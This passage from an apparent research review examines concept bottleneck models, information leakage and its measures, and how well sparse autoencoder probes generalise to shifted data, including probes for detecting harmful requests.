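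The row with a prototype weight of 0 also shows a result missing from the main results, the contrastive loss without the prototype loss. Sinha and colleagues chose not to report it there because, they said, it would defeat the purpose of keeping concepts consistent. It averaged 66.1%, the same as the base network. The prototype loss without the contrastive loss averaged 65.6%, and the two together averaged 67.3%. If these differences are larger than the noise, the losses help only when used together.

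### Identical rows

Several results in the paper are identical to a tenth of a percentage point (or to the whole point, for digits) where one would expect small differences:

- UnsupCBM has exactly the plain network's accuracy in all 12 Office-Home transfers, all seven DomainNet transfers and all six digit transfers.
- SENN matches the plain network in nine of the 12 Office-Home transfers, and the base network matches it in 11.
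- SENN and the base network have the same accuracy in all 15 of the other transfers. DiSENN shares their scores on the six digit transfers.
- BotCL matches SENN in six of the seven DomainNet transfers.
- Changing the number of concepts from 65 to 256 or 512 left the full method's accuracy the same in all 12 Office-Home transfers.

Nineteen exact matches between UnsupCBM's scores and the plain network's are very unlikely to be chance. Retraining even a single network with a new random seed usually shifts its accuracy by a few tenths of a point, and these two networks have different architectures. The plain network's scores on Office-Home and DomainNet also apparently came from another research group.

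Sinha and colleagues remark that SENN is roughly a standard network with extra parameters and some regularization. That could explain similar scores, but not identical ones. They also credit UnsupCBM's discriminator, which may help the model ignore the difference between domains, for its good results on transfers from photographs to art and from sketches to paintings. But the plain network, which has no discriminator, has exactly the same scores on both transfers.

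The matches may come from a copying mistake or from placeholder values that nobody replaced. A smaller inconsistency is that the full method scores 62.1% on the transfer from product pictures to art in two tables and 63.5% in a third, with the same settings. These problems make the comparisons with SENN, UnsupCBM and the base network less reliable, which weakens the argument above that the concept layer alone adds nothing. They don't show that the full method's own scores are wrong.

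Transfer accuracy was the same with 65, 256 and 512 concepts, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as a sign that a few concepts hold all the relevant information. If so, transfer accuracy is also a poor guide to how many concepts an explanation should have. The researchers chose as many concepts as classes so that each class would have at least one, but this leaves room for the label-repeating concepts discussed earlier. Overlap results with 512 concepts could have helped rule these out, but they report only accuracy for those models.

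### What the results support

Sinha and colleagues' results support the claim that their extra losses made a self-explaining network's concepts more consistent within classes without lowering its average transfer accuracy. On Office-Home, overlap was double that of SENN and accuracy was 1.7 points higher. The full method also beat every other method compared, including the plain network, in 20 of the 27 transfers. This is useful for someone who already wants a self-explaining network and has a few labels from the new domain.

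Their broader claim is that the concepts themselves carry over between domains. The most direct evidence is that, for five randomly chosen concepts per dataset, the training pictures that best illustrate each concept in the source domain look like those that best illustrate it in the target domain. One Office-Home concept covers flat screens, including both televisions and monitors, which are separate classes, so at least that concept doesn't just repeat a label.

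The pictures are suggestive, but the researchers judged them by eye and named the concepts themselves. On VisDA, they describe one concept as capturing things with wings, "namely airplanes and oddly shaped cars". Cars don't have wings, so the concept may instead capture an outline or a smooth metal surface.

### Later work

Later research has mostly used other measures. Sinha and Zhang's survey lists low same-class overlap as a general weakness of concepts learned without labels, but cites only the 2024 paper as evidence. Xu and colleagues measured transfer accuracy for concept models, but compared the concepts with human labels instead of with one another.

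De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, retrained SENN and BotCL as baselines for their own new model. They paired each model's concepts with human-labelled ones as favourably as possible and computed the F1 score of the match. They did not use same-class overlap or transfer accuracy. They tested BotCL with its contrastive loss and with a reconstruction loss in its place.

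| Dataset | SENN | BotCL, contrastive | BotCL, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| MNIST, adding two digits | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects and animals | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| skin lesions | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| bird species | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

SENN's concepts matched the human labels better on all five datasets. In Sinha and colleagues' results, BotCL had the higher overlap for every target domain, often by a factor of two. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the datasets and training setups differ, but they suggest that picking the model with the higher overlap could mean picking the one whose concepts are less like those a person would name.

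An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They trained BotCL on artificial pictures in which combinations of five shapes determined the class, so they knew which concepts the model should find. With 15 concepts, BotCL classified 99.8% of the pictures correctly, but a single concept usually covered several shapes. Its purity score, which measures how consistently each concept corresponds to one shape, was 0.74. A simple clustering method scored 0.98 for purity but had an accuracy of only 75%. BotCL's loss rewards concepts that pictures of the same class share, and a blend of shapes can satisfy it as well as a single shape can.

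## Can a model score well with meaningless concepts?

A concept bottleneck model should base its class predictions on its concepts alone. If the concepts carry no information about the class, the model should do no better than guessing. In several experiments, such models did far better, because the numbers standing for the concepts also carried other information about the input. This leakage means that high class accuracy doesn't show that the named concepts explain the predictions.

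### A concept unrelated to the label

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which knowing the concept does not help predict the label. Each data point is a position on a plane and comes from one of four clusters. The concept is roughly "in the upper half".

| Average height of the cluster | Concept | Label |
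|---|---|---|
| 2 | present | 1 |
| 1 | present | 0 |
| −1 | absent | 1 |
| −2 | absent | 0 |

Half of the points with the concept have label 1, and so do half of the points without it.

The researchers trained a small network to detect the concept. A second classifier then predicted the label from the network's output. The second classifier was right 49.5% of the time when given a hard concept (a plain yes or no). Its accuracy rose to 85.6% with a soft concept (a number between 0 and 1).

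A soft score reflects how high a point lies, not just which half it is in. From top to bottom, the four clusters might get scores of about 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02. The second classifier predicts the majority label among the three training points with the closest scores, so it easily learns that scores near 0.98 or 0.12 go with label 1.

In another version of the dataset, no point had the concept, so the right answer was always "no". Accuracy was 47.4% with hard concepts and 98.1% with soft ones.

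### A message in the second decimal

The same thing can happen with much smaller differences. Suppose a "round face" detector gives every alarm clock a score of 0.70 and every rotary telephone 0.71. Both objects have round faces and both scores count as "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. A user who reads the explanations sees nearly the same value for both objects, but the second stage can separate the two classes by the last digit. There are 50 two-digit scores that count as "yes", from 0.50 to 0.99, so one concept could in principle distinguish 50 classes.

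A simple second stage limits this. A linear stage needs very large weights to use a difference of 0.01, and it can't decode an arbitrary code from one score. In the four-cluster dataset, the best single cut-off would get about 75% of the labels right. But with dozens of concepts, a linear stage can combine many small differences.

Some of the extra information in a soft score is legitimate. Lockhart and colleagues made a third dataset in which points with label 0 were ambiguous, so a detector's uncertainty about the concept was a real clue to the label. Hard concepts gave 51.9% accuracy. The researchers then ran the detector many times with random neurons switched off and averaged its yes-or-no answers. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the original four clusters stayed near 50%. The average preserved the useful uncertainty but not the point's exact position.

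### Earlier experiments with digits

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues found that the concept outputs contain more than the concepts when both stages train together, because the model can lower its class error by storing extra information in the concept scores. To prevent this, they suggested training the concept stage without the class labels.

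Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this remedy isn't enough. They trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5. A second network then had to use the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. When Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test, they got 67% with soft concepts (probabilities) and 51% with hard ones (yes or no).

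Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept score depends on how far an input lies from the detector's boundary, so it gives some information about where the input lies relative to the others. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit pictures vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Another test used synthetic data with three independent concepts, where the label was 1 if at least two were present. A model trained with labels for only two of the concepts still predicted this outcome almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, although the correct values of those two concepts allow only 0.875. The model's score for each of these concepts also contained information about the missing one. Adding an unlabelled spare slot for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the model often didn't use the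 slot for it.

Leakage also distorts conclusions about the world. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that if a "tremor has increased" score predicts Parkinson's disease well, this doesn't show that increased tremors and Parkinson's occur together in the data, because the score may contain other information.

### Bottlenecks built from random concepts

A random control shows how much accuracy a model could get without meaningful concepts. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) analysed a common design in which each concept score is a weighted sum of a pretrained network's activations, and the second stage is also linear. They replaced the concept weights with random numbers and left them untrained.

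Let d be the number of activations and k the number of random concepts. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the activations, with weights w. The average squared error with which a second stage can copy its output from the random concepts is at most

E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The error reaches zero at k = d because d random sums of the d activations give d equations in d unknowns, which are enough to recover the activations. A bottleneck with as many concepts as activations therefore loses no information, whatever the concepts are called.

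Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested whether a model can score well with meaningless concepts by using phrases picked at random from a dictionary. They used CLIP, a pretrained network that converts pictures and text into lists of 512 numbers. A concept's score is the similarity between the picture's list and the phrase's. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, 64 random phrases gave about 90% accuracy. A linear classifier on all 512 numbers got about 95%.

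Their remedy is to arrange the classes in a tree. The model might first separate animals from vehicles, and then one kind of animal from another. Each step has its own concepts, so vehicle concepts aren't used to tell a cat from a dog. The table compares the tree with an ordinary flat bottleneck that has the same total number of concepts. The meaningful concepts come from a language model, and the figures are percent accuracy.

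| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
| human actions | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| bird species | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

In the flat model, replacing random phrases with meaningful ones added less than two points on CIFAR-10 and about one on TinyImageNet. Someone who saw only the 90.9% might credit the concepts with nearly all of it. For birds, the meaningful phrases added 13 points.

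With random concepts, the tree was less accurate than the flat model, but with meaningful ones it was about as accurate, so its accuracy is better evidence that the concepts matter. The tree still scored 76.5% on CIFAR-10 with random phrases, far above the 10% expected from guessing. Its advantage over the flat model disappeared when Wang and Paschke gave each of its four decision points as many random concepts as the whole flat model had.

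A method can give better evidence that its concepts matter without showing that they are correct. The flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat. The tree didn't, but its explanation for classifying a kingfisher still included "orange streaks", which that bird didn't have.

### Why using fewer concepts helps

If each class depends on only a few concepts, the second stage has fewer numbers from which to recover hidden information. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the number of non-zero weights in the second stage divided by the number of classes:

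NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. The researchers recommend comparing models at the same NEC and suggest an NEC of five because a person can easily check that many concepts.

The paper's own method, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to find which concepts are visible in the training pictures. The table compares it with random concepts and with LF-CBM, an earlier method that also doesn't need human concept labels. All the models have an NEC of five, and the figures are percent accuracy.

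| Dataset | Pretrained network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| bird species | CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet | trained on ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| bird species | trained on birds | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, the NEC limit separates random concepts from meaningful ones fairly well. On CIFAR-10, random concepts averaged 77.5% accuracy over NEC values from 5 to 30 but only 67.6% at an NEC of 5, while VLG-CBM scored about 88.6% on both measures.

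With five concepts per class, the random concepts in the last row beat LF-CBM by 15 points and came within seven points of VLG-CBM. The network had already learned to tell bird species apart, so even a random mixture of its activations contains a lot of information about the species. Accuracy at a low NEC therefore still needs to be compared with a random control on the same network.

NEC also can't detect every kind of bad concept. The label-repeating concepts discussed earlier would have an NEC of one, the best possible value. A single soft concept can leak information, as the four clusters show.

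Some papers list only the five concepts that contributed most to a decision, but this does not limit the model to using those five. Srivastava and colleagues checked how much such lists leave out by deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed between 49% and 98% of predictions in three existing methods, so for those methods the top five concepts often did not explain the decision. It changed 0.12% of predictions in VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of five.

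### Testing by intervention

Setting concepts to their correct values is a more direct test of whether a model uses them properly. Class accuracy should rise as a person corrects the concepts if the model relies on what they mean. If it relies on hidden information instead, the corrections may erase that information and lower accuracy.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into an intervention score:

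S = A(second stage trained on correct concepts) − A(the model's own second stage)

Here, A is the class accuracy when every concept has its correct value. The subtraction accounts for second stages that are too simple to do the task even with correct concept values. The ideal score is 0.

In one experiment with artificial pictures of 3D shapes, two models both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% class accuracy, but their intervention scores were 0 and 0.67. Setting every concept to its correct value lowered the class accuracy of the model that scored 0.67 to about 33%, although all its concepts had already been on the correct side of the threshold. The corrections only changed scores like 0.71 to 1, but the model had been relying on that difference. This reliance was not detectable from class accuracy or concept accuracy.

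Parisini and colleagues regard a bad result on this test as proof of leakage, but they don't think a good result rules it out. Concept embedding models, for example, can do well despite leakage. For each picture and concept, such a model produces one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's predicted probability. An intervention selects one of the two. Many of these models are also trained with random interventions, which always select the vector that matches the correct concept value. These models can therefore improve their results by storing extra information about the class in whichever vector is correct.

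For a crow with black wings, the "black wings present" vector could contain a stronger hint that the bird is a crow than the "absent" vector does. Selecting the correct vector would then raise accuracy even if the model made little use of wing colour. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and found it on two of the five datasets they tested, including the bird photographs. They also note that removing up to 90% of the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of concept embedding models on birds.

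### Measuring leakage directly

Several measures are meant to quantify leakage without interventions, and most use entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, which is 1 bit when y has two equally likely classes. The mutual information I(a; y) is how much knowing a reduces that uncertainty. Below, c stands for the correct concept values and ĉ for the model's.

**Conditional information.** *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what soft concepts reveal about the class beyond what hard concepts reveal. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the same formula:

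leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This matches the idea of leakage closely, but both terms have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the class from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together. They estimate each entropy by averaging the negative log of the probability that the corresponding classifier gives to the right class.

The estimated leakage can be negative, although the true leakage can't be, because extra information can't increase uncertainty on average. If the first classifier gives 0.50 and the second overfits and gives 0.55, the estimate is −0.05. Of the three types of classifier the researchers tried, random forests often produced negative estimates and XGBoost rarely did. Because the measure depends on the choice of classifier, a positive estimate can also be wrong, and that error is harder to notice. The tests used only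 artificial data.

**Concept-task and inter-concept leakage.** Parisini and colleagues compare each concept with its own correct labels. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information about the class:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the four-cluster dataset, the correct concept carries no information about the label. A soft score that revealed the label perfectly would have a CTL of 1, the maximum. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two concepts carry about each other:

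ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A model's CTL and ICL scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts. Both scores were close to zero for models with hard concepts, as they should be. Across eight versions of the test data, the correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL.

Both measures can miss leakage. They compare total amounts of information, so a badly detected concept could lose some of its real information, gain as much hidden information, and score 0. They are also computed on one or two concepts at a time, but a second stage could combine hidden information from many.

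A model can get an excellent score by ignoring its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL, where lower is better, of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scored so well because it predicts the class from the picture instead of the concepts.

Published scores aren't always comparable either. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) credits its formulas to earlier work, but its version of ICL divides both amounts of information by the entropies of the predicted concepts. The version above divides each amount by its own entropies.

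**Impurity scores.** The oracle impurity score (OIS) comes from a 2023 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and others. It requires training a small network for every pair of concepts, to predict the correct value of concept j from the model's representation of concept i. Let πᵢⱼ(ĉ, c) be the network's AUC and πᵢⱼ(c, c) the AUC when it starts from the correct value of concept i instead. Then

OIS = (2/k) √( Σᵢⱼ [πᵢⱼ(ĉ, c) − πᵢⱼ(c, c)]² )

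where k is the number of concepts. The niche impurity score (NIS) extends the idea to groups of concepts. It tests whether a group that doesn't include concept j can still predict concept j.

Parisini and colleagues found serious faults in both OIS and NIS. OIS was well above zero for models with hard concepts, often as high as for models with a lot of leakage. It also varied widely between measurements of the same model, because each measurement trains new networks. NIS was very high for hard concepts and tended to fall as leakage rose. Even so, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) relies on low OIS and NIS as evidence that its training method reduces leakage.

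**The LEAK score.** Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, begin with the concepts least related to the class. A classifier that sees only these should do badly. The researchers add concepts one at a time, from the least to the most correlated with the class, and train two linear classifiers at each step, one on the model's concept values and one on the correct values. The gap is the difference between their F1 scores:

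LEAK = (1/(k·Z)) Σₗ max(F1(first l predicted concepts) − F1(first l correct concepts), 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 score for the correct concepts, so its maximum is 1. The table gives results for an ordinary bottleneck model trained on human concept labels and two models trained on labels from foundation models.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept score | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | ordinary | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
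| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| celebrity faces | ordinary | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| bird species | ordinary | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The paper calls the concept score an AUC, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a value like 0.25 would mean that the detectors were reliably wrong. The researchers may have rescaled the scores, but the ranking is still informative. VLG-CBM predicted "male" or "female" from faces almost perfectly, but it had the lowest concept score and the most leakage of the three models. VLG-CBM limits how many concepts its second stage uses, but LEAK measures the information in the concepts themselves.

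On birds, LF-CBM predicts species about as well as the ordinary model, even though its concepts are much worse. Its LEAK score is nearly zero, but that doesn't rule out leakage. Each species has its own fixed set of concept labels, so with enough concepts, the correct labels identify the species almost perfectly, and the model's concepts can hardly do better. Debole and colleagues also note that a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

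### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He starts from the fact that concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Without a concept such as "scales", a model may be unable to recognise reptiles. A list is complete only if the picture X adds almost nothing about the class Y once the concepts C are known:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

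Human labels are too expensive to cover every concept. Concept lists written by language models are also incomplete, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than black-box models. When a list is incomplete, a model without leakage must lose some accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people would accept that.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a leftover part Rᵢ, and R stands for all the leftovers. Then:

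- Sufficiency means that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The leftovers contain everything about the class that the concepts lack.
- Localisation means that I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Here Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the representations and correct values of all the other concepts. What concept i contributes to the prediction is in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, he also trains the model on the ordinary class loss calculated with every concept set to its correct value. He proves that minimising this loss maximises I(Y; R | C), provided that interventions affect only the concept part and the second stage is flexible enough. He has no such proof for localisation, but argues that neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and that reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

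### His experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga made the bird task incomplete by keeping only 22 of the 112 concepts. He trained the second stage of his low-leakage model only on correct concept values. His leaky model, a hybrid, used the same 22 concepts, but its second stage also received 500 unnamed activations. He trained the hybrid with the extra loss.

| | Little leakage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
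| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate, and its concepts were almost as good. Correcting its concepts also raised its accuracy. Several leaky models, including the hybrid, gained nothing from corrections on this task or got worse without the extra loss, but all of them responded better with it.

He then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. For two low-leakage models trained with different random seeds, the figure was 4.45, and for a hybrid trained without the extra loss it was 2.01.

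In a more surprising test, he picked 22 neurons in a black-box network and set them to the correct concept values during training, without a loss for predicting the concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 81%.

The pattern held on four more datasets, with one exception. On an animal task with only nine of 85 concepts, some models stored the leaked information in the concept scores. The extra loss made them more accurate than the low-leakage model at first, but their accuracy fell as concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote some of that information. The pattern therefore depends on leaked information being stored where interventions don't change it.

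These results show that leakage does not always make interventions useless. They are weaker evidence that the models reason with the concepts, because the extra loss trains a model to do well when its concepts are correct, which is nearly what the intervention test measures.

### Can a user still reconstruct the decision?

Critics object that when a model uses information outside its listed concepts, a user cannot work out how it reached a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of every concept model with an incomplete list, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

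The first part of his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Even an incomplete list of concepts can explain why a model chose "crow", though it can't explain why the bird is a crow. If a model uses only hard concepts, a user who knows the weights can reproduce every decision from the list, including the wrong ones. A user of the hybrid has 22 named values and 500 unnamed ones. Across the whole test set, the hybrid also correctly classified at least a quarter of the pictures that the low-leakage model got wrong, and the unnamed activations may have been decisive for those pictures.

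The similar top weights don't settle this, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The deletion test by Srivastava and colleagues would be more informative. It would replace the 500 unnamed activations with their averages and count how many predictions change. It would also answer Espinosa Zarlenga's complaint that claims about leakage and interpretability are unfalsifiable, because it gives a specific meaning to "the concepts explain the decision".

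In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the tumour grade score also encodes clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase them and change the recommendation for the wrong reason. Benign leakage would keep those clues in a separate, unnamed part of the model, so correcting the grade would be safer. But the doctor still wouldn't know that the recommendation depended on signs of spread, and couldn't check whether the model was right about them.

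Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken interventions when the data change, and that it may help a model learn shortcuts. He sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, but they are a central concern for someone who wants to use a concept model in a new domain.

Parisini and colleagues recommend training several kinds of second stage on the correct concept values before building a concept model. If none is accurate enough, the concept list is incomplete, and unless more concepts can be added, they would conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would build the leaky model anyway. That makes sense when accuracy and the ability to correct the model matter most, as long as users know that the listed concepts are only part of the reason for a decision. But the leaky model doesn't provide the whole basis of a decision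 to someone who has to verify it.

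## Do sparse autoencoder features hold up on shifted data?

A network's own transfer accuracy is no evidence about its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, so researchers test the features directly. They build a small classifier from a few features, train it on one kind of text and test it on another. Three teams compared such classifiers with ordinary probes in 2025. The SAE classifiers generalised worse in two of the tests and had mixed results in the third.

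### Why researchers expected SAE features to help

An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to each of the thousands of activations in a layer, so it can pick up almost any regularity in its training data. If the harmful requests in a training set often end in a bracket and the harmless ones don't, a probe for harmful requests may learn to detect brackets. It will then fail on requests with different formatting.

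An SAE feature is supposed to correspond to a concept the model uses, such as danger or violence. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expected SAE probes to do better on new kinds of data because a probe limited to a few such features should have fewer opportunities to learn something irrelevant.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, build an SAE probe in four steps:

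1. Run the labelled texts through the language model and record every SAE feature's activation at the last token.
2. For each feature i, compute the difference between its average activation on the positive and the negative examples, dᵢ = |mean⁺ᵢ − mean⁻ᵢ|.
3. Keep the k features with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those k activations.

With k = 1, training only has to choose a scale and a cut-off for one feature.

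SAE probes also have less information to work with than ordinary probes, because the features don't capture everything in the activations. As expected, ordinary probes did better on data like their training data. Researchers hoped that probes using a few meaningful features would do better when the data changed.

### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and tested probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they first picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then added sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the candidates and picked again. They picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks the second time, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training data was scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When some of the training labels were flipped, a single SAE probe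 did no better than logistic regression.

For the test on shifted data, the team used eight of the tasks:

- Three asked whether a text contains a certain phrase, such as "living room". The shifted texts were in another language.
- Three asked whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician. The shifted versions altered the names or replaced the figures with cartoon characters.
- Two asked about grammar and logical entailment, and the shifted versions were existing, more extreme test sets.

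They compared one SAE probe with logistic regression on the raw activations, using 300 shifted examples. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

The researchers first suspected that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant features. For three tasks with poor results, they had one language model describe the eight features with the largest differences and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.02 on "living room" and 0.05 on entailment. On the politician task, the paper reports an increase of 0.08, but this is presumably a misprint for a decrease, since the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant features weren't the main problem.

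The main problem was that good features stopped working on shifted data. One feature, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the team translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one.

On English text, the descriptions "living rooms" and "the English phrase 'living room'" fit the same inputs, so none of the label-scoring formulas discussed earlier could have distinguished them. Testing on shifted data showed that "living rooms" was too broad. The descriptions also gave little indication of how well a feature would transfer. Of the eight features, the one that did best in French, with an AUC of 0.65, had a description about laboratory equipment and scientific experiments.

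### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested a concept of more practical importance, whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 examples, taking harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another.

To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as putting the text in capitals.

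Ordinary linear probes were close to perfect, even on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature did worse, although it came close in some cases. Probes on five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on data like the training data, but lost more accuracy under the shift than ordinary probes. The team had predicted that they would lose less if the SAEs were high-quality.

One possible reason was that the SAEs had not been trained on real chat conversations, so the researchers trained them further on the chat model's own answers. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Probes on the SAEs' reconstructed activations were also slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

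The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs in another way. While preparing the data, the researchers looked at which SAE features best separated the two collections, and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before training any probes, which protected the ordinary probes from shortcuts they might have learned.

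After the project, the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and work on other approaches, such as comparing the internals of related models. They said the probing results alone were too weak to justify this decision, but other groups had also reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge from models and steering their outputs. The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating puzzling model behaviour.

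### Can a model tell that it can't answer?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information given. Answerability is a good abstract concept to test because it takes very different forms. A passage may omit the date a question asks for, or an equation may contain a variable with no value.

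They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and tested them on four other datasets. Each SAE probe used a single feature out of 131,000. At the later of the two layers tested, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for the ordinary probe. The results on the other datasets varied:

| Dataset | Best SAE features | Ordinary probe |
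|---|---|---|
| short passages with questions | a few matched the ordinary probe | fairly good |
| equations | several good | good |
| questions about a celebrity's age | a few fairly good | poor |
| yes-or-no questions | poor | no clear advantage reported |

Both kinds of probe generally did worse at the earlier layer. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Training on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD made most results worse, perhaps because the yes-or-no dataset contains only one type of unanswerable question.

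The researchers also searched for features using labels from each new dataset. They found good ones for equations, celebrities and yes-or-no questions at the earlier layer, but these were not the features they had found using SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues see this as a sign that SAEs have potential if selection methods improve. But such features are of little use without labels from the new domain to identify them, and an ordinary probe can train on those labels too.

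### Later evidence

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes trained on synthetic examples to detect personal data in text for Rakuten's AI agents generalised to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result, but the task may also suit SAEs. Smith and colleagues note that in the tests by Kantamneni's team, SAE probes did better on simple tasks for which one feature was highly relevant. An SAE seems more likely to have a feature for phone numbers than one for harmful intent.

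*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines a different kind of shift, in which known concepts appear in new combinations. For example, a method may be trained on data where concepts 1 and 2 occur together and 2 and 3 occur together, then tested on 1 and 3 together. Both SAEs and linear probes can fail this test when a network stores more concepts than it has activations.

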